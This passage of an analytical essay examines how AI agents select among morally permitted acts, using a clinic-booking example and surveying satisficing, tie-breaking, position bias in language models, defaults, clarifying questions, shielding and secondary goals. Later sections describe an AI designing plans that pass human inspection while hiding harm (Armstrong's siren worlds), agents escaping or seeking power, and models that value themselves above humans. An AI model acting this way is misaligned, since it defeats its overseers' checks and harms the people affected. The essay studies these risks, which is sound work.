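A simple maximizer would need nothing more to choose among the permissible acts. Ullmann-Margalit (2007) argues in *Difficult Choices* that rational choice theory treats no choice as difficult in principle, because when the aim is to maximize some value, the only difficulty is working out which option does so. For the clinic's agent, that option is T.

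### Acting on someone else's wishes

Someone can order lunch for her boss without being hungry herself, as long as she knows that he dislikes fish. Similarly, the clinic's agent could use morality to determine which acts are eligible and the wishes of its *principal*, the person it acts for, to choose among them. The director's instruction doesn't favour R over T, but she probably also wants to keep on good terms with the other clinics and has no ambition to run their bookings. These wishes give the agent a reason to do R or S that is neither moral nor its own.

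This is the most natural reply to the argument for T, but it requires the agent to know wishes that the director never expressed. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger 2026) describes systems that infer people's preferences from their past choices. It also repeats a warning that such a system can become more accurate by changing the preferences instead of predicting them better. A streaming service that keeps suggesting one type of film may lead the viewer to like that type. Similarly, an agent that did T might find a year later that the director had come to approve of running the region.

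The director may also have no settled wish. She might value both the extra appointments and the other clinics' independence, but be unable to say how much of one is worth how much of the other. Chang designed her proposal for AI with such cases in mind. She argues that machines that make choices for people should recognize hard choices, stop, and wait for a person to decide. The person can then commit to one of the options, which Chang thinks the machine can't do for them. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she says that a system distorts people's values if it ranks options that are on a par, and that doing this on a large scale amounts to misalignment. She thinks the problem can be fixed, though at some expense.

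Wang shares the concern but criticizes the proposal. Chang doesn't say whether she means language models, which can easily explain why a choice is hard, or programs that act directly. People have long relied on ordinary software that can't recognize hard choices either. A self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be useless and probably dangerous.

Wang also examines why current designs miss hard choices. Many systems with several goals combine them into one score using fixed weights, so any two options are either ranked or tied. Others keep every option that no alternative beats on all goals at once, which leaves too many options. In the clinic's table, each act with a higher value also has a larger footprint. A system designed for high value and a small footprint would therefore keep all five acts, including doing nothing, and couldn't distinguish a hard choice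 from an easy one.

Wang suggests using several scoring models with slightly different weights, each representing one reasonable way to trade off the goals, and treating a choice as hard when the models rank the acts differently. For example, one model might subtract 0.2 points from an act's value for each point of footprint, while another subtracts 0.4.

| Act | Score at 0.2 | Score at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
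| R | 59.6 | 59.2 |
| S | 74 | 73 |
| T | 82 | 64 |

Both models put S above R, so that choice is easy. They disagree about S and T, and would still disagree if T were 2 points better, so this pair also passes the small-improvement test. The result depends on which weights the designer considers reasonable. If the range ran from 0 to 0.2, the models would agree on T. Wang offers the idea as a conceptual sketch and hasn't tested whether it works in practice.

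A system that recognizes a hard choice can hand it to a person, pick an option at random, or resolve it. Wang uses *resolve* to mean coming to prefer one option through deliberation, as Sartre's student might by reconsidering what matters most to him. Wang knows of no technology that lets an AI revise its goals in this way. Some systems can modify their own reward models, but only under higher-level rules set by people.

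### Interests of its own

Future AI systems might have wants or be able to revise their own goals. If so, they would have a basis for choosing when their moral reasons left several acts open. Wang sees this as a possible advantage because random picking breaks the link between an agent's internal states and its acts. If anyone ever wants to hold AI agents accountable for hard choices, the agents will have to resolve those choices rather than pick at random. Wang stresses that this is a big "if" and warns that such agents might drift from human goals and become harder to interpret. People may also want to make some trade-offs themselves, even if machines become able to.

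An AI with interests of its own could also regain the prerogative. If it disliked managing other clinics, it would have a personal reason to do R and leave them alone. But if it liked having influence, it would have a personal reason to do T in addition to the moral one.

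## Search order, tie-breaking and default acts

If nobody tells the clinic's agent how to choose among R, S and T, its choice may depend on the order in which it considers its plans, how it breaks ties between equal scores, or even the layout of the page it is reading.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gives an example of how much this leaves open. An agent gets utility from making paperclips, and its goal is an expected utility of at least 0.5. In one minute it can press a button that makes a single paperclip. It could meet its goal by pressing the button and doing nothing else. It could also meet it by first rebuilding itself as a machine that only presses the button, or as a maximizer, which would press the button too. It could even become a maximizer of something unrelated, because pressing the button raises or lowers nearly any quantity v, so either a v-maximizer or a v-minimizer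 would have a reason to press it. Or the agent could escape, send out a second agent to turn the universe into cream cheese, and then press the button.

A goal of "at least 0.5" doesn't require a satisficer to minimize effort, time or change to the world, though people tend to imagine that it will. Armstrong concludes that designers who want minimal impact have to build it in deliberately.

If effort counts against a plan, an agent with an easier plan would avoid the work of turning the universe into cream cheese. But then the agent has a further goal, saving effort, which its makers never mentioned. The agent might also press the button because its program tries short plans before long ones. In that case, the harmless result comes from the search order, and a different order could produce a different result.

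### Stopping at the first adequate option

In 1955, the economist Herbert Simon described how people with limited time and knowledge can choose without comparing every option. They examine options one at a time and take the first that reaches a threshold. They lower the threshold if they find nothing for a while and raise it if good options come easily.

A search of this kind examines the options in some order a₁, a₂, …, aₙ and returns the first aₖ that belongs to P(A). With a threshold of 50 and a constraint against threats, an agent that follows the order N, R, S, L, T rejects N, accepts R and stops. In the reverse order, it accepts T immediately. Only the relative order of the permitted acts matters, so R, S and T are each chosen in 40 of the 120 possible orders.

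A programmer could have an ordinary reason for using any of several orders.

| Order in which the program examines acts | Result |
|---|---|
| Smallest footprint first | R |
| Most common first | R |
| Most recently used first, if the agent last did S | S |
| Highest estimated value first | T |

The last order is natural for a planning program, because examining the most promising options first usually finds a good plan quickly. In such a program, the threshold of 50 makes no difference, because the agent would have accepted R but finds T first and chooses it, as a maximizer would.

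A designer could tell the agent to keep looking until the effort of another look would outweigh its likely gain. But estimating that gain also takes effort, and so does deciding how much effort to put into the estimate. At some point the designer has to end this regress with a fixed rule.

AI agents built on language models sometimes take the first adequate offer without being told to. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which agents acting for customers receive proposals from agents acting for restaurants or building contractors. The customers' agents accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. The lowest rate was GPT-4.1's in the contractor market, where it chose the third proposal only 13.3% of the time. The paper interprets this as satisficing and warns that businesses could gain more by replying faster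 than by improving their offers.

The order of the search results mattered much less. When a list showed three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each business about equally often. A designer who had tested only the list would have concluded that order didn't affect these agents.

When the market returned a hundred search results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. One suggested reason is that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early proposal from one of them.

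### How software breaks ties

A program that does compare all its options may give two of them the same score, as happens with S and T if it subtracts a human manager's costs from their value. If it must return a single highest-scoring act, it usually picks between them by position. Python's `max` function returns the first of the tied items, and `argmax` in the numerical library NumPy returns the lowest of their indices. Either function would select S with the clinic's table in its usual order and T with the order reversed. The order of the list then decides between a footprint of 5 and one of 90, though the programmer who typed it in probably didn't think of it as making that choice.

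Rounding error can also break a tie. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, so in standard floating-point arithmetic 0.1 + 0.2 comes out larger than 0.3. If S scores 0.3 and T's score is the sum of 0.1 and 0.2, T wins by less than one part in a thousand trillion. A programmer can prevent this by treating extremely close scores as equal, but the program then needs another rule for breaking the tie.

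Noise has a larger effect when the agent estimates values by simulation. Suppose the results of single runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the agent averages 100 runs for each act. Each average then has a standard error of 1 point. If S and T are equal, the agent will choose each about half the time. If T is actually 1 point worse, the agent will still choose it about 24% of the time. Language models add more noise because they usually draw each word, or piece of a word, at random from a probability distribution. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is, and at temperature 0 the model takes the most probable word or piece.

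Designers can also decide in advance what happens in a tie. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) considers systems in which many copies of a model vote on an answer. If the vote ties, the system can report that there is no consensus. It can also ask more copies or pick one of the leading answers at random, but then the user doesn't learn that there was a tie.

Without such a rule, some models give answers that hide ties. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked models whether an item was among someone's top choices when a tie made the answer indeterminate. GPT-5.2 answered "uncertain" 63% of the time, but Gemini never did. When asked to list the top choices instead, GPT kept the tied items together 60% of the time, while Gemini always broke the tie.

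### Position effects in language models

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested how much a product's position on the page affects what shopping agents buy. They built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four, and asked models to buy one for a typical person. For each of eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, they generated 500 pages, randomly shuffling the products and varying their prices, ratings, review counts and labels. They then estimated how each feature affected the choice with everything else equal.

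All three models studied in detail favoured the top row, but they differed over the columns. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. If all eight products were identical, an unbiased agent would choose each position 12.5% of the time. The estimates imply that GPT-4.1 would choose the top left corner about 37% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time and either of the two middle places in the top row about five times as often. For both models, moving a product up a row was worth roughly as much to its seller as being able to double the price.

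Telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce its effect. The effect also remained strong when the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list, so it was not due to how the models read images.

Real products usually differ in many ways, so position is only one of the things that can affect an agent's choice. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, removed two of the main differences, rating and price. Their agents chose between two products on separate pages of a shopping site. In some trials the products had the same rating, and in others the researchers also edited the pages to make the prices equal. The table shows how many percentage points more or less often an agent chose a product when it saw that product first.

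| Model | Same ratings | Same ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −10.5 | −47.4 |
| GPT-4o | −26.5 | −39.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −38.3 | −23.5 |
| GPT-5 | −2.1 | −5.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +92.0 | +92.7 |

Of the 17 models, 13 were sensitive to order when ratings and prices matched, and most of those favoured the product shown second. Making the prices equal more than quadrupled the order effect for Gemini 2.5 Pro but reduced it for Claude Sonnet 4, so removing other differences doesn't always increase the influence of position. GPT-5's small effects weren't statistically significant.

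*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when models chose between interchangeable software tools, such as five weather services that could all answer the same question. The researchers rotated the list so that each tool came first once per question. Models tended to favour either one service, wherever it appeared, or certain positions in the list. When no tool clearly stood out, position mattered more.

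### Results from 2026

Later experiments confirm that order can determine a model's choice, but show that the effect varies greatly. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 hotel-booking tasks, each with the options in two different orders. Five models chose the first option 88% to 100% of the time, regardless of price or quality. All five had at most 8 billion parameters, although some other small models did compare the hotels. The remaining 23 responded to the hotels' features, and the more capable models did so more consistently. Their preferences differed, but choosing by a stable preference for cheap or highly rated hotels is different from choosing by list order.

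A model's overall choices can hide a position effect. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) point out in *A Cue's Hidden Price* that if two products take turns being listed first, a model that always takes the first option will choose each exactly half the time. The model then looks indifferent, even though the order predicts every choice. They found a tendency to choose the first option in their own experiments on matched headphones and coffee machines.

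The clearest evidence about ties comes from models acting as judges. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) describes a test in which a model compared two candidates four times, once in each order under each of two prompts. At temperature 0, Qwen produced 929 two-to-two ties, and in 905 of them it had voted for the first-shown candidate every time. That candidate was always labeled A, so the result could partly reflect a preference for the letter.

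How often order decides a choice depends on the model and the task. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a study of models choosing between texts, order decided the choice on 8% to 84% of items, with a median of 40%. Order can also matter more in longer lists. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that models' answers shifted towards the beginning of the list as the number of options grew, even though the correct answers were spread evenly.

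Other tests found that an option's position had little effect. *Maya a1* (2026) rotated the options in classification tasks with a correct answer, and a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model changed its answer on at most 2.4% of items. *PerSo* (2026) asked 15 models to choose between two persuaders, and 12 of them chose the first between 45% and 58% of the time. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) found that explicit task requirements could override the effect of position when models chose between similar tools.

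These results fit together fairly well if models rely on position mainly when they lack a strong reason to prefer one option. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that position bias in model judges is strongest when the candidates are close in quality. R and T differ greatly in value, so a model that compared their value would probably not be swayed by their order. But a model that only checked whether each act was permitted would have no reason to prefer either, and might then choose based on their order. This is an inference from experiments on choosing headphones, hotels and software, and none of those experiments involved choosing among morally permitted acts.

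### Choosing the rule on purpose

A designer can specify a selection rule so that list order doesn't determine the choice. Four common rules would work as follows at the clinic.

| Rule | What the agent needs to know | Result at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Named default | the act the director named | R, if she named R |
| Status quo | what is already in place | R, if reminders already go out |
| Customary act | how often people take each act | R, with a frequency of 0.60 |
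| Ask the principal | the director's answer | whichever act she chooses |

The first three rules all produce R under these assumptions, but each can fail.

#### A named default

A default act may fall outside the permission set. Many designers would choose "do nothing" as the default because it seems safe, but at the clinic the threshold forbids doing nothing (N). The designer then has to either let the default override the permission rule or choose another default. Overriding the rule makes sense if the worst that can happen is a missed opportunity, but not if someone is relying on the agent to act.

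Naming R instead avoids this problem until R also stops being permitted, for example because patients withdraw their consent to receive messages. The director could write down a second and a third choice for such cases. The agent would then be doing Simon's search again, but in an order the director chose with the acts in mind.

#### Keeping things as they are

Under a status quo rule, the agent prefers the permitted act that changes the present arrangement least. This works well when the present arrangement is tolerable and can continue without the agent, but an agent halfway through a task may have no such arrangement to return to. A surgeon who stops mid-operation leaves the patient worse off than if she had finished or never begun. Likewise, if the clinic's agent stops after moving 900 of 2,000 bookings to a new calendar, the staff will have two incomplete lists of patients.

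The usual remedy is to plan a safe way to stop at each stage, either by finishing the step or by undoing it. Someone therefore has to design and test a procedure for "doing nothing".

It can also be unclear what the status quo is. If the agent sends the clinic's reminders every morning, preserving the status quo could mean sending them again tomorrow or taking no action, which would stop the reminders. The rule also protects whatever arrangement is already in place. If an earlier version of the agent had done T, preserving the status quo would mean continuing to run the region's bookings.

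#### Doing what people usually do

An agent that follows custom removes the acts that the permission rule forbids, then takes the most frequent remaining act in its base distribution. Custom can reflect knowledge that nobody put into the agent's instructions. For example, clinic managers may send reminders because they have learned what patients will accept.

Which permitted act is most common depends on how someone divides up the acts. Sending a reminder (R) has a frequency of 0.60, and S has 0.17. If the records instead list reminders by text, email, telephone and letter as four separate acts, each with a frequency of 0.15, S becomes the most common permitted act, although nobody's behaviour has changed.

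Custom also gives no guidance in situations people haven't faced before, and a familiar act may be different when a machine does it. A manager might phone ten patients in an afternoon, while software could phone every patient every evening.

#### Asking the principal

Asking the director seems the safest rule, because the acts are already permitted and she can say which one she wants. It also fits Chang's proposal that machines should hand hard choices back to people. But the quality of her answer depends on what the agent asks, when it asks and how it presents the options.

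A clarifying question can be too vague to help. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives the example of a financial query that left out the year. A model that asked for "more context" got only a restatement of the query and then gave a wrong figure, while one that asked which period the user meant got the year and gave the right figure.

A precise question can also fail if it concerns the wrong thing. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two simulated shoppers choosing between headphones A and B. The shopping agent asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, and both shoppers answer comfort. Neither cares much about battery life, on which A and B are equally good. They differ in how they weigh comfort against a third feature, which the agent doesn't ask about. The agent recommends B to both, but B is worth more than A to one shopper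 (0.801 versus 0.530) and less than A to the other (0.525 versus 0.760). Similarly, if the clinic's agent asked the director whether she preferred texts or emails, it would not learn whether she wanted to run other clinics' bookings.

The layout of the options can steer people as well as models. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) cites an experiment with three columns of products in which people made 45.3% of their choices from the centre column, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), position affected people choosing from a list of songs more than it affected most models. A director with no settled view might therefore choose S partly because it appeared between R and T on her screen.

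An agent can also read too much into the director's answer. When Cherep and colleagues told shopping agents that a user was on a tight budget or valued high ratings, that preference dominated the agents' decisions and largely suppressed other considerations. If the director said only that she cared most about missed appointments, a similar agent might take this as a request for T.

### When to ask

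Questions also take up the director's time, so an agent that asks about every choice saves her little work. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes that an agent ask only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and improve what it does next.

For example, suppose the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the director would welcome T, which would then be worth 100 to her, and a 70% chance that she would consider it worthless. S is worth 75 to her either way. If the agent doesn't ask, it should do S, since T has an expected worth of only 30. If it asks, it can do T when she welcomes it and S when she doesn't, for an expected worth of 82.5 (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 75). Asking is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than 7.5 points' worth of her time and trouble. The agent should never ask her about the colour of the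 type in the reminders, because the answer would gain nothing.

Present systems don't follow this rule closely. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which ten language models asked too few clarifying questions and did worse as conversations went on. When a request lacked information that a tool required, agents tended to invent it instead of asking for it.

Agents that do ask may ask too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from the instructions for 84 tasks, then supplied it at different points during the work. On one set of tasks with an unclear goal, they measured how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

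| When the agent learned the goal | Success in at least one of three attempts |
|---|---|
| At the start | 80% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% |
| After 30% | 50% |
| After 50% | 44% |
| After 70% | 39% |
| Never | 40% |

Learning the goal no longer helped by 70% of the way through. Information about which data to use stayed useful for longer, up to about the halfway point, because agents could discover some of it themselves.

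The researchers also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through and Claude's 50%, long after an answer about the goal would have been most useful. At the clinic, an agent with these habits might have signed many agreements before asking the director whether she wanted any.

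### Predictability and exploitation

An advantage of a fixed rule is that people can predict what the agent will do. If the director names R as the default, she can expect reminders for as long as R remains permitted. She can also predict the result of a search if she knows the search order, and how a tie will be resolved if she knows which item the program returns.

A position effect in a language model is harder to foresee, because nobody chose it and it can change without warning. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. If a clinic had put its preferred options at the bottom to suit the preview, the official release would have favoured the others.

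Outsiders can exploit whatever part of a rule they control. Kireyev notes that by reordering its hotels, a booking site could decide nearly all the purchases of the five models that fixed on the first option. Someone who wanted the clinic's agent to do T could try to get T to the top of its list. If the agent followed a default instead, the order of the list wouldn't matter, but an outsider might find a way to make the default forbidden. A rule that preserves the status quo favours anyone who can change the situation before the agent looks at it. If the agent always asks the director, someone could word the options misleadingly, or bury an important question among so many others that the director approves it without reading it.

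Secrecy gives little protection, since a seller can learn an agent's habits by testing it repeatedly. Preventing other people from controlling the selector's inputs is more effective. The clinic could keep its list of defaults in a file that only the director can edit, and the agent could shuffle any list it receives from outside before reading it. Shuffling would stop a supplier from deciding which option comes first, though a model with a strong position effect would still choose an option because of its place in the list.

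Someone who exploits these rules can only get the agent to do something in the permission set. At the clinic, this excludes threatening the patients but not T.

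## A second goal pursued inside the permitted set

An agent can also choose among permitted acts by pursuing a second goal. It first removes the forbidden acts, then does whichever remaining act yields the most of some quantity W:

act = the a in P(A) with the highest W(a).

W is then a *secondary maximand*, whether a designer wrote it into the program or it arose by accident in training. A second goal can select any of the clinic's three permitted acts, depending on what it measures. The figures below are invented, like the earlier ones.

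| Second goal | R | S | T | Act chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most patient records the agent can read | 2,000 | 2,000 | 300,000 | T |
| Fewest days until the work is finished | 1 | 5 | 200 | R |
| Largest share of patients offered a choice of times | 0% | 100% | 50% | S |

How much the agent cares about W doesn't affect its choice. Multiplying W by any positive number, however small, leaves the acts in the same order. So does any other change that keeps larger amounts ranked above smaller ones, such as taking logarithms.

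In a person, a faint wish usually loses to stronger ones. Suppose the manager is slightly curious about other clinics' patients, so that each thousand records is worth 0.01 points to her. When she gave her own costs double weight, R scored 50 and T scored 20. Her curiosity raises T to about 23, so she still does R. The two-step agent weighs nothing against its curiosity, because the permission rule has already allowed R, S and T, and W counts only records. It picks T, which leads by about 3 points, and would do the same if the lead were a millionth of a point. A developer who finds that an agent has a slight preference for data therefore can't dismiss it as too weak to matter.

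### Second goals that designers declare

The philosopher Isaac Levi gave second goals a formal role in his 1986 book *Hard Choices*. Levi considers people who must act before they have resolved a conflict among their values. An option is admissible if it is best on at least one ranking they still take seriously. If several options are admissible, they can choose among them by a secondary criterion, such as which has the least bad worst case.

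Wang's two scoring models illustrate this. T was best when the model subtracted 0.2 points for each point of footprint, and S was best when it subtracted 0.4. R was never best, so only S and T are admissible. S's lower score across the two models is 73 and T's is 64, so an agent with a cautious secondary criterion would choose S, while one with a taste for records would choose T.

*Lexicographic* choice ranks options as a dictionary orders words, using the second letter only when the first letters match. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) applies this to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. The paper's agents maximize a first reward, then a second without giving up any of the first, and so on. The paper proves that its algorithms converge on behaviour that is optimal in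 this sense, and also uses them to impose safety constraints.

How much the second reward matters depends on what the first one measures. If the clinic's agent first maximizes value among the acts that threaten nobody, only T remains, so the second reward has no effect. If the first reward is 1 for any permitted act and 0 for any forbidden one, R, S and T tie, and the second reward determines which of them the agent picks. A designer could also use the second reward to choose among acts within 25 points of the best, which would leave S and T.

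In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues put the rules in a separate program called a *shield*. They write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold now, next or always. A rule might require that the water in a tank never fall below one litre, or that a valve, once open, stay open for at least three seconds.

The designers compute the shield in advance from these rules and a simplified model of the environment. They treat the environment as an opponent in a game, and the shield keeps the agent out of any state from which that opponent could force a violation. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake long before it reaches the edge. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions before each decision or check the learner's choice afterwards and correct it only if it is unsafe. Either way,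 the learner maximizes its reward over the actions the shield allows.

Alshiekh and colleagues want the shield to restrict the agent as little as possible, which makes sense when the reward describes what people want. In their driving example, the rules cover lanes, red lights and speed limits, while the learner handles how quickly and smoothly the driver wants to travel. But minimal interference also gives the agent the largest possible set of acts for pursuing the second goal. At the clinic, an agent shielded against threats and rewarded for fewer missed appointments chooses T. A shield that checked the agent's choices afterwards would never intervene, because T would already be its first choice.

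If the designers added a rule against taking over other clinics' bookings, the shield would have to apply it early, for example by blocking the first agreement that the agent couldn't later cancel.

### Moral rules first, then the task

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) adapt shielding to morality in *Acting for the Right Reasons*. In their example, a simulated robot must carry a package across a narrow bridge as fast as it can. People wander about and may fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot rescues them. The robot pushes a person in if it moves onto the part of the bridge where they are standing. It learns rules that link facts to duties: it must wait if someone is on the bridge, and it must rescue anyone who is drowning. The shield removes every move that violates these duties, and the robot's delivery policy chooses among the rest.

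The duties conflict when a person on the bridge blocks the way to someone who is drowning. If the robot hasn't learned which duty comes first, it picks one at random. If it picks waiting, the shield forbids the move towards the bridge but allows the robot to move in other directions or stand still. A "moral judge", either a person or a program, can afterwards tell the robot that it should have attempted the rescue, and from then on it gives rescue priority. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a first version and tested it in simulated bridge worlds. The robot learned its duties from this kind of feedback and acted on them, though the tests also exposed limitations.

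Some of the same researchers handle conflicts differently in a later design. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-part system that can contain agents of almost any design, including language models. A moral module works out which types of action are permitted, a decision-making module chooses the action that best serves the agent's task, and a guard blocks any action that fits none of the permitted types.

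Their running example is an AI therapist. A patient writes about going to the park to self-harm. At first the moral module's rules require it to protect private data, including the patient's location, so the system does nothing. A moral adviser, such as a human overseer, corrects it, and it learns that reporting a foreseeable risk takes priority over privacy. In a further case, the patient also asks it not to intervene. The rules also favour following patients' wishes, and they don't rank that duty against reporting the risk. The moral module therefore permits either reporting the risk or respecting the wish, and the decision-making module has to choose.

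A module built to serve the task thus settles a serious moral conflict. Jahn and colleagues suggest that it could estimate the danger and an intervention's chance of success, but also consider the effects on its own objective. If that objective rewarded keeping patients in therapy, the module might stay silent to avoid losing this one. The guard would allow this because respecting the wish is on the permitted list. The random draw in the 2024 design would not use the evidence about risk, but it wouldn't favour the provider's interests either. The adviser could supply the missing priority, though perhaps only after the system had made the choice.

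GRACE also makes it easier to inspect how acts are permitted than how one is selected. Its moral module must reason in explicit logic, while its decision-making module can be a neural network. The moral module passes on an unranked set of permitted types. At the clinic, this set would show that R and S are both permitted, but not that S is morally better. The decision-making module would receive that information only if the moral module also sent its reasons, which is optional.

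Designers still have a good reason to include a second goal. In *Disentangling AI Alignment*, Baum (2025) imagines that everyone accepts a single moral theory and builds it into their AI agents. One agent goes out to do the Jones family's weekly shopping and never comes back, because the theory requires it to help people in the greatest need instead of running errands for people who are fairly well off. Baum thinks it may be permissible to build an agent that gives its owner's aims proportionate weight. If the moral theory permitted shopping, a second goal of getting the groceries would lead the agent to buy them and return.

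### What happens to everything else

In 2014, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that when a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values. This can happen even if the objective doesn't reward the extremes themselves, because changing an omitted variable may slightly improve one that counts, and the objective doesn't penalize the change.

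Suppose the clinic's agent sends reminders, and its second goal is to raise attendance as much as possible. Reminders can add at most 60 points, and each message adds half of what remains. The first message adds 30 points, the second 15, and the tenth about 0.06. Patients would be tired of the messages long before the tenth, but their annoyance isn't part of the goal, so the agent keeps sending messages even after the tenth.

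If the director allowed at most three messages per patient, the agent would send three to everybody. Such a rule limits how far the agent can pursue the second goal but gives it no reason to stop sooner. More generally, in linear programming, the mathematics of maximizing a weighted sum within straight-line limits, some best plan lies at a corner of the permitted region if a best plan exists and the region has corners. An agent that may send up to three messages and make up to two phone calls, each of which helps a little, will send all three messages and make both calls.

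An omitted variable goes to an extreme only if moving it helps achieve the goal. The colour of the type in the reminders will stay as it is if it has no effect on attendance. The best plan can also lie well inside the limits if the goal includes a penalty for each message. Both points depend on the designer knowing which variables matter, and T changes many that a director would never think to list, such as which clinic gets the popular morning appointments.

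### Plans that pass every test

So far, the permission rule has correctly identified which acts are permissible. In practice, people often decide whether to permit a plan by inspecting it, and an unacceptable plan may pass.

In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), Stuart Armstrong imagines an extreme case in which a superintelligent AI is secretly evil, but its makers allow it only to design future worlds for people to inspect. Any world they approve comes into being. The AI looks for the world with the most suffering that will still pass inspection. A whole future is far more complicated than any set of checks, so the AI has plenty of room to hide the suffering. Armstrong calls the result a *siren world*. The inspection defines the permitted set, and the amount of suffering is W.

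A similar problem can arise without an evil designer if people search all possible worlds for the one that does best on inspection. They may find a *marketing world*, which is optimized for seeming good. Armstrong compares two superintelligences, one looking after independent, happy people and the other controlling human-like puppets. The second will probably do better on any outward measure of happiness, because it can make its puppets say and do whatever scores highest.

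The rarity of siren and marketing worlds gives little protection against an AI that maximizes W, because such an AI doesn't choose at random. Armstrong accepts that these worlds are rare, and thinks a random choice among acceptable worlds would probably avoid them. Siren worlds are arguably rarer than good ones because they need both hidden suffering and the means to conceal it. In the discussion below the essay, one objection is that nobody can search through whole universes. The reply is that people might ask an AI to simulate the results of its own plan, glance at them and approve.

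Armstrong suggests limiting the search. If people consider 25 yes-or-no decisions that could shape the future, there are 2²⁵ combinations, or about 33.6 million. He thinks so few worlds are unlikely to include a marketing world, as long as none of the decisions introduces an AI that optimizes for passing inspection.

T harms nobody and really meets the clinic's rules, so it is not a siren plan. In a siren version, the director would approve the plan from a two-page summary, while an annex gave the agent permanent rights to every patient's records. She could add annexes to her checklist, but an agent that wanted the records would then look for a plan that passed the longer checklist.

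### Counting the goals that favour each step

Designers may not know an agent's second goal even when they wrote its training reward, because a reward shapes how a neural network behaves without necessarily becoming the network's goal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that we can still draw some conclusions about such agents by counting the goals they might have.

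Suppose the clinic's agent can either send the reminders and close the task, which leads only to R, or first ask other clinics for access to their calendars. Asking leaves three permitted outcomes open: S, T, and a smaller version of T that covers only neighbouring clinics. Four outcomes can be ranked without ties in 24 ways (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and each outcome comes first in six of them. In 18 of the 24 rankings, therefore, the agent can reach the top outcome only by asking for access.

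The general proof works by swapping R, in any ranking that has it on top, with each of the other three outcomes. This gives three new rankings that favour asking for access, and no two swaps produce the same ranking. At least three rankings therefore favour asking for access for every one that favours closing the task. In the paper's example, the video game character Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and eventually reach either a cherry or an apple. Four of the six possible rankings of these outcomes favour staying alive.

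The result requires a decision procedure that is *retargetable*, but not necessarily a maximizer. Retargetable means roughly that whenever the procedure's settings lead to the smaller group of outcomes, enough changes of setting would lead it to the larger group instead. An agent that picks an outcome at random qualifies, and three times in four it would pick one reached through the request for access. A program that takes the same step whatever its settings doesn't qualify. Turner and Tadepalli call the tendency power-seeking because the favoured step keeps more outcomes within reach.

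The count gives every ranking equal weight, but real second goals may not be spread so evenly. If training rewarded finishing quickly, most of the resulting agents might send the reminders and stop. The result also depends on how someone divides the outcomes, since counting a takeover of ten clinics separately from a takeover of eleven adds another outcome behind the second step. The count also doesn't make T likely, because T comes first in only six rankings, the same number as R.

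Constraints also change how many rankings favor each step. If the director forbade any takeover of other clinics' bookings, requesting access could lead only to S, and half the rankings would favor each of the two steps.

### Do language models have second goals?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) looked for stable preferences in 18 open-source and five proprietary language models. They compiled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and required the models to choose between two at a time by answering A or B. They presented pairs in both orders, combined the answers, and tested whether a single utility scale could account for them.

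Larger models had firmer preferences and were less likely to contradict themselves by preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x. Coin tosses would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible answer patterns are cycles. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%. The researchers also report some disturbing preferences, including cases in which models valued themselves above humans.

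Their statistical model treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of preferring x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

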